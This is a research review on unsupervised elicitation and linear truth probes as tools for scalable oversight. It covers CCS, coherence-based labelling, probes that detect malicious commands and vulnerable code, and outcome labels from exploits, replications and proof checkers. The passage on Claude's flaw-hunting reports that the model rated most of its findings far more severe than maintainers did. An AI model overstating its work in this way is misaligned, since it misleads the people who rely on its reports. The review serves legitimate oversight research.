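Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result for the code reviewers in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a linear probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 0.67 with the 8-billion version.

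The training examples contained nothing about security. The concept came from the prompt, which included a question about whether the commands were suspicious, and the probe only had to detect whether "yes" or "no" was the true answer. So a supervisor may not need labels for each concept if a truth direction works across many subjects and they can put the question into words.

### Finding truth from consistency alone

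Some researchers have tried to find the truth direction without any labels. The first well-known method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). For each question, it completes the prompt once with "yes" and once with "no". A linear probe turns the two sets of activations into probabilities, p₊ and p₋, that the completed statement is true. Training minimizes the average of

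[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term penalizes contradictions, and the second penalizes uncertainty. Answers of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, answers of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and answers of 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. Before fitting the probe, the method subtracts the average activations of the "yes" group and the "no" group separately, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.

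Truth satisfies both conditions, but so does anything else that reverses between "yes" and "no". Suppose a prompt says that Alice thinks a claim is true. "Alice would agree with this answer" holds for exactly one of the two completions, so a probe for Alice's opinion has as low a loss as a probe for the truth. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of confident, consistent answers, and the loss does not distinguish between them. Which set the probe finds depends on which one the activations express most strongly. Canavan and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration by Farquhar and colleagues that CCS can pick up agreement with a character in the prompt. The loss is also the same if every answer is reversed, so someone still has to decide which end of the direction means "true".

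Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger condition. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another:

score = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the terms. The search starts with a few random labels, often eight, then adds or revises one at a time and fixes contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and sometimes one that does not, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then prompt or fine-tune the model with the resulting labels. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

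| Task | CCS | Coherence method | People's or correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer a common misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not reported | 79.7 | 80.5 |

For the third task, the last column uses one person's judgment of each pair. The fourth task matters most here because five human annotators averaged only 60%, so the method elicited an ability that its human judges did not have. But everybody has the concept of an author's gender, so the judges lacked only a fact, which the bloggers had reported themselves.

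Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make their method fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but did not tell the model. The method did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem does not depend on mentioning the sun. The method's labels can be coherent without matching what the supervisor wants.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that much simpler methods did nearly as well. Showing the model a few examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap between an untrained model and one shown many correct labels. This is consistent with the result that labels must correlate with the target, because that result is about fitting a readout to the labels. Here the examples show the model what the task is and how to answer it, and the wording of the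 question identifies the concept.

Some of Shrivastava and colleagues' other findings weaken the superhuman result. The untrained model scored about 75% on the blog posts, compared with the roughly 65% Wen and colleagues had reported. Correct labels raised accuracy only to about 78%, so there was little left to elicit. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on the same task, label accuracy rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%. On the misconceptions task, the rule for spotting contradictions used the correct labels, which can inflate the score. With about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, correct labels improved accuracy by about ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods gained less or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect such techniques to elicit superhuman knowledge from very powerful models.

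*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defends the general approach, arguing that the pretrained model gives the search a starting point by assigning low coherence to most false but consistent sets of answers, which contradict its training text. This explains why the method works on school mathematics and misconceptions. The argument is much weaker where the training text is wrong, as with the contaminated cell line, because the false labels may then be more coherent than the true ones.

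Canavan and colleagues changed maths problems by adding a sentence in which a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy, compared with at most five when the researchers added extra punctuation. On political statements, nearly every method tracked whether the speaker leaned left or right, even when the researchers asked in the prompt whether the statement was factually correct.

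The code data matter more to the reviewers. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, except the probe trained on comparing numbers, which never saw those sequences. Real collections of code are probably unbalanced in this way. The methods were also overconfident. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgments, their scores varied about as widely on the value judgments as on the maths, although only the maths has a right answer. Combining several probes, or adding easy labelled examples to CCS, only sometimes helped.

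Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, and they acknowledge that some of the datasets are unrealistic. They also point out that a method could fail in real use without anyone noticing. They knew that a probe had learned politics instead of facts only because they had the correct labels for both.

### Hidden facts, impractical tests and missing concepts

People already had all the concepts in these experiments, such as arithmetic correctness, malice or an author's gender, because the researchers needed reliable labels to score the results. Even the hard questions had known answers. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), for example, used the top two of five levels of competition mathematics as its hard set. An experiment could more closely imitate a supervisor who lacks a concept by using a small model trained only on text from before the concept existed,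 then scoring the student with labels made afterward.

The evidence is fairly good for hidden facts. The supervisor can state the question, label the easy cases correctly, and hope that the same direction works on the others. If a biologist can tell from genetic tests which of a few hundred cell lines were contaminated, a probe trained on those lines has a reasonable chance of classifying the rest correctly. The main danger is that the probe learns a more prominent property that correlates with contamination in the labelled lines, such as whether other researchers have published doubts about them.

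A supervisor whose test is impractical to run also has a concept and a clear question, and may be able to get correct labels for small cases. For example, reviewers can prove things about a fifty-line program that they cannot prove about a million-line one. But the gap between fifty lines and a million is much greater than the one between school and college science, and programs simple enough to verify differ from large ones in more than size. The model may not know the answer either, and Canavan and colleagues' results on value judgments suggest that its score would not reveal this.

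If a supervisor lacks a concept, their labels can correlate with it only through something else. Until the nineteenth century, people called both jadeite and nephrite "jade" without distinguishing the two minerals. A supervisor then could have correctly labelled thousands of stones as jade, but those labels would not have trained a probe to tell jadeite from nephrite. If a process had later turned the jadeite into nephrite, the probe would still have classified the stones as jade.

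Labels for a mistaken concept can correlate strongly with the missing concept without the labellers noticing. Suppose chemists in 1890 had labelled every lead sample with an unusual atomic weight "impure", and that half of these samples contained a real contaminant while the other half came from uranium ores. A model might represent contamination and origin along separate directions. A probe fitted to the chemists' labels would then lie halfway between them, about 45 degrees from each. It would agree with most of the labels, so the chemists would think it was a good detector of impurities. They could discover the mistake by purifying the flagged samples and finding that half of them kept their unusual weight. Labelling more samples by the same rule would not separate the two groups.

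## Code safety and scientific claims as test cases

Purifying the lead would have exposed the chemists' mistake because the result would not have depended on what they believed. Labels based on outcomes like this one may help get past the limits of a supervisor's judgment, since a supervisor can record what happened without understanding why. The label can come from a working attack in code, a proof checker in mathematics, or a repeated study in the experimental sciences.

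### Three claims about a program

A flaw in a program is usually a hidden fact, because engineers have named hundreds of kinds of flaw and can usually confirm one once somebody points to the faulty line. Confirming that a program is safe requires an impractical test. A danger that nobody has named, such as Spectre before 2017, is a missing concept.

Even a perfect detector of named flaws could not show that a program is safe, because the program could contain a flaw no one has named. The evidence from probes covers only named flaws, because researchers need labels to score their tests.

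### What probes detect in vulnerable code

By 2024, a large production model had a direction for security vulnerabilities. According to a survey by Lee and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues found it in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, along with features for deception and the Golden Gate Bridge. The Templeton team used sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, so the model had formed the direction without anyone specifying the concept. But people had to recognize what the feature meant, which they could do because they already knew what a vulnerability was. The same method could find a direction for an unnamed danger without anyone realizing it.

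Later studies measured how well such signals separate flawed code from sound code, mostly on pairs of functions from before and after a real repair. The most recent, *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026), used a more flexible readout than a linear probe, with about 570,000 parameters. The readout combines four layers and learns which tokens to weigh most. Chance is 50%, or an AUROC of 0.5, throughout this table.

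| Study | Code | Readout | Flaws like those in training | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | C | One direction | 87–88% of pairs in the right order | Other families of flaw: 84% of pairs on average |
| Wiryadi | Python | Linear probe | AUROC of 0.77–0.85 on single functions | Unseen types of flaw: 61–67% of pairs |
| Lbath and Amini | C and C++ | Weighted over tokens and layers | 66% of single functions right | Newer code: 60% of single functions right |

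The transfer between families in the first row suggests that these directions might help detect unfamiliar dangers. For example, a direction fitted to memory errors ranked the flawed version higher in most pairs where the program disclosed private information. But the direction may partly track edits in general. To rule this out, Melo and colleagues would have needed pairs from ordinary edits that fixed no flaw, and the closest collection they found had only 16 examples.

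They also showed that a probe can seem to detect security flaws when it only detects what the code does. Given two kinds of flaw, a probe could tell which kind a vulnerable program contained with a median AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for telling vulnerable programs from repaired ones. This makes sense if a program that builds database queries looks different from one that copies memory, whether or not either has a flaw.

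Wiryadi trained probes on four types of flaw that are common in Python, such as database injection, and tested them on 147 real flaws of other types. Those types were new to the probes, but the models had presumably read about them, since their training text included years of writing on security. The experiment therefore tests whether labels for some named types of flaw can find a direction that also covers others. In preliminary runs on the types of flaw that dominate C and C++, the probes did no better than chance, and Wiryadi could not tell whether the language, the small sample or the type of flaw caused this.

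Lbath and Amini's reported 60% accuracy comes from a more realistic task, in which the readout scores each function without seeing its repaired version. It labeled both functions in a pair correctly 22.3% of the time and reversed the two labels 2.3% of the time. In the remaining 75.4% of pairs, it gave both functions the same label, which is correct for one of them. Its accuracy was therefore 22.3 + 75.4/2 = 60.0%.

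The readout flagged 60% of the vulnerable functions and 40% of the others. In a project with 1,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, it would flag about 6 of the vulnerable ones and 396 of the rest. That many false alarms make it of little use to a reviewer, but it matches the best result from two systems that reason through several steps with the same model, and it takes about a second instead of minutes. When the researchers asked the models for a direct verdict on the same prompt, accuracy was 7.4 to 8.7 points lower.

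The readout scored 4.2 points lower when it averaged over the tokens instead of learning which ones to weigh, so the evidence of a flaw is probably in a few places. Similarly, *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) built a "code security" direction in Llama 3.1 8B and found that tokens in an insecure function pointed strongly against it. One example is the function gets, which reads input without limiting its length; fgets would be safer. A flaw like this can be linearly available at the faulty call but hard to detect in an average over the whole program. Spectre would be harder to detect, because each of its instructions is harmless in isolation.

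The models in these studies are much smaller than the ones that now find flaws in widely used software. The difference in size could matter a great deal, because *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) found that probes did better on larger models. It found no clear advantage for more complex probes over linear ones. In most of those tests, the prompt included labelled examples, which helped the model work out what the question was.

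Other researchers have looked for correctness instead of safety. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared four models' activations for correct and incorrect solutions to the same tasks. The representation they extracted ranked solutions better than the models' own probabilities or stated confidence. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, fitted a probe to Qwen3-4B's hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. On 444 programming tasks, the probe predicted whether the code would be correct with an AUROC of 0.88, or 0.84 after adjusting for prompt length. Since no program existed yet, the probe could only be estimating whether the model would succeed, which may depend mostly on the task's difficulty.

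None of these studies tested a probe on a flaw that people could not recognize, because the vulnerable functions they used contain flaws that somebody had already found and understood. Lbath and Amini plan to test on flaws disclosed after each model's training ended, which would at least ensure that the model had not read about them in training.

### How many reported flaws are real

Models that search for flaws and demonstrate them provide many more outcome labels. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate flaws found by its Claude models. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, up from 91% in late May. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the projects' maintainers, some without outside review, and the maintainers had patched 629.

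The 94.2% does not carry over to the other five-sixths of the candidates, because the program prioritizes flaws that look severe. The figure is also generous, because Anthropic's confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, such as those outside the attacks a project tries to resist (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure, although they take a long time to arrive.

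Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, doubted an earlier version of the figure. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined five findings and found three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one vulnerability. Garrity also found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

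An earlier count by Anthropic shows a similar gap. Of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. Running a program can show whether it misbehaves on a given input, but people still have to judge whether the misbehaviour is dangerous, which depends on who can reach the code and what they could gain. Labels for "unsafe" are therefore less objective than labels for "faulty", even when they start from a demonstrated fault.

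### What a working attack leaves out

As Herley noted of security claims, a working attack can prove a program unsafe, but no event proves one safe. Researchers usually fill this gap by treating the repaired version as the safe one, although the repair shows only that one flaw is gone. The resulting errors are not random. For a program x,

P(x gets the label "unsafe") = P(x is unsafe) × P(someone finds the flaw, if there is one).

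Suppose that of 1,000 programs, 100 contain a familiar memory error, another 100 contain a timing leak of a kind nobody has named, and 800 are sound. Testers find 80 of the memory errors and none of the timing leaks, then label the other 920 programs safe.

| Programs | Number | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Unnamed timing leak | 100 | 0 | 100 |
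| Sound | 800 | 0 | 800 |

The 20 missed memory errors do little harm because they lower that group's average label only from 1 to 0.8, so those programs still rank above the sound ones. The 100 missed leaks do much more harm. Those programs get the same average label as the sound ones, so a probe with enough data will learn to classify them as sound, and more labels from the same testers would only make it more confident.

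Outcome labels can still identify flaws the supervisor has no concept of if the attacker is more capable than the supervisor. Reviewers could plant a random 128-bit secret in a program's memory, let a strong model attack the program from outside, and check whether the model returns the secret. The chance of guessing it is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸, so a correct answer shows that the secret leaked, even if nobody can follow the attack. If a model had discovered Spectre in 2015, reviewers who had never heard of the attack could have used this test to label vulnerable programs "unsafe". As in narrow elicitation, they would only have needed to understand the consequence, which here is that the secret leaked.

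A failed attack would show only that this attacker did not succeed, and a later model might. The check also covers only harms that reviewers thought to test for by planting a secret. None of the probe studies above used labels from attacks that people could not explain, although similar plans exist. Lbath and Amini, for example, propose passing risky functions to more capable agents, which would try to build a working demonstration.

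### Whether a finding will replicate

The usual outcome label for a scientific claim is the result of a replication, in which researchers test the same question on new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the largest recent effort, covering 274 claims from 164 papers. By the most common standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, 49.3% of the papers replicated. Across the thirteen standards the researchers applied, the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The median correlation between pairs of standards was only 0.51, so a supervisor's choice of standard would noticeably change the training labels.

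A working attack proves that code is unsafe, but neither a failed nor a successful replication settles most empirical claims. A failed replication may differ from the original study in a way that matters, or it may miss a real effect by chance. A successful one can also mislead. For example, a laboratory that orders the same contaminated cell line will repeat the original mistake.

People predict these replication outcomes fairly well. The replications were part of SCORE, a program funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Its two methods for collecting human forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time at best, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Such forecasts may be too optimistic. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) found that markets in which researchers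 bet on replications overestimated the chance of success across 70 studies.

Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, trained three AI systems to predict expert assessments of scientific claims. The systems roughly matched the distribution of the experts' judgments but could not separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. The experts' own forecasts did correlate with whether the claims replicated, so informative labels were not enough in this case. The systems used features of the papers, knowledge graphs and simulated markets, so the result does not show what a probe on a current language model would find.

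Training on outcomes did not solve the problem either. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained simulated traders on 402 replications, describing each claim by 41 features such as its statistics and its authors' characteristics. The traders bet that all 30 new claims would replicate, at prices between 0.61 and 0.76, and were right about 17. When human researchers traded alongside them, the combined market was right about 16, although its prices were on average closer to the outcomes than the simulated traders' prices in four of the six fields. Several hundred examples would also be far too few to identify a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

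Small samples can make a method look better than it is. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had language models play the participants in 14 earlier studies and checked whether the original effects appeared. Nine of the studies had replicated. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 77%. If the score counts replicable studies as the ones to detect, calling all 14 replicable would score 78%.

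More labels may come from AI models that redo published analyses. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), language models reanalysed the original data of published studies and reached the same conclusion in 80% of those they could assess. Where human reanalyses existed, the models agreed with the original conclusion 95% of the time and the human analysts 83%. This would make one kind of label easy to produce, but it would only establish that the conclusion follows from the data, so even a perfect reanalysis of data from contaminated cells could confirm a false claim.

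### Forecasts that beat the experts

The closest case to superhuman scientific judgment comes from neuroscience. Language models correctly predicted the results of proposed studies 81% of the time, compared with 63% for human neuroscientists, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* reports that the top fifth of the experts reached only 66.2%, although each participant judged just nine scenarios. The models were older open ones, such as Llama 2.

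The studies' results served as labels, so people could score the predictions without being able to make them. But the test used the models' predictions, not a probe, so it doesn't show whether the models represented "this study will find an effect" as a linear direction. A model could also get full credit for predicting a result that later failed to replicate.

*SAE-Audit* (2026) tried to predict from a clinical trial's protocol, written years before the outcome, whether the trial would be completed. A linear probe on a language model's activations sometimes did better than asking language models directly. Completion is a suitable label here because nobody knows the answer when the trial begins. However, it depends largely on factors such as funding and recruitment, and a completed trial can still show that the drug does not work.

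### Truth probes on scientific statements

A supervisor might avoid needing outcome labels for every question by fitting a truth direction to easy statements and applying it to hard ones. Linear probes do well on easy statements. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Bürger and colleagues in which a classifier on the activations of Llama 3 8B labeled unambiguous statements as true or false with 94% accuracy.

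A probe trained on one kind of falsehood can fail completely on another. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a probe trained on 4,026 true and false statements, drawn from science questions and common misconceptions, reached an AUROC of 0.947 on new statements of the same kind. When the model wrote citations, the same probe distinguished real ones from invented ones no better than a probe that used no labels. A probe trained on citations could distinguish them, so the activations did contain the information needed to do so.

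By contrast, the probe that Canavan and colleagues trained on comparing numbers did detect malicious commands. One possible reason is that their prompt asked whether the commands were suspicious, which gave the model a statement to evaluate. The citation probe ran as the model wrote the names and titles, and the prompt did not ask whether they were real. If so, a truth direction helps most when the supervisor can put the question into words, which a supervisor who lacks the concept cannot do.

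Probe performance also varies by subject. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance. It reports that a non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.84 for anatomy and 0.61 for abstract algebra. The model answered 68% of the anatomy questions correctly and 34% of the algebra questions, so the probe may have done badly on algebra mainly because the model did not know the answers.

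### Proof checkers as labellers

Mathematics provides the cleanest outcome labels. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and a small program verifies every step from the axioms. As *TheoremBench* (2026) notes, this program accepts or rejects each proof, so nobody has to judge whether an argument is convincing.

Suppose a model finds a way to do a standard calculation in fewer operations than experts thought possible, and writes a proof that the method works. If the proof passes the Lean checker, anyone who understands the statement and trusts the checker can label the claim true without following the argument. The label is just as reliable if the proof uses ideas that no mathematician has seen before. The claim itself is in familiar terms, though, since people know what it means to count operations. The checker does not help with a statement whose terms nobody understands,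 because somebody must still confirm that the formal version matches the intended meaning.

Proof checkers can also supply both kinds of label, since a checked proof shows that a claim is true and a checked proof of its negation shows that it is false. A rejected proof shows only that the attempt failed, so the labelled claims are limited to those that current provers can settle. These may differ from the rest in more than difficulty. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a program that invents and proves conjectures, and such a program could produce many labels. It rediscovered a research-level theorem, but its developers say that the statements they highlighted were relatively natural to guess.

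Reviewers could train a probe on code by labeling programs with a working attack "unsafe" and programs with a checked proof "safe." The proofs are useful because a failed attack does not show that a program is safe. However, a proof covers only the dangers that its specification includes. The proofs for the seL4 kernel, for example, did not cover Spectre attacks. Proven programs also tend to be small, so the probe might learn size instead of safety unless reviewers matched the two groups by size.

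None of the studies of code, science or mathematics described above tested a probe on questions its labellers could neither answer nor check at the time, then scored it against later outcomes. Proof checkers would make such a test possible. Researchers could take a model whose training ended before a conjecture was settled, fit a truth probe to statements that people had already proved or disproved, and apply it to the conjecture. Results that overturned a common expectation would be the most informative, because a probe that merely reflects prevailing opinion would get them wrong. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the model might represent the answer in a form the probe cannot read, or might represent it only after a long search for a proof.
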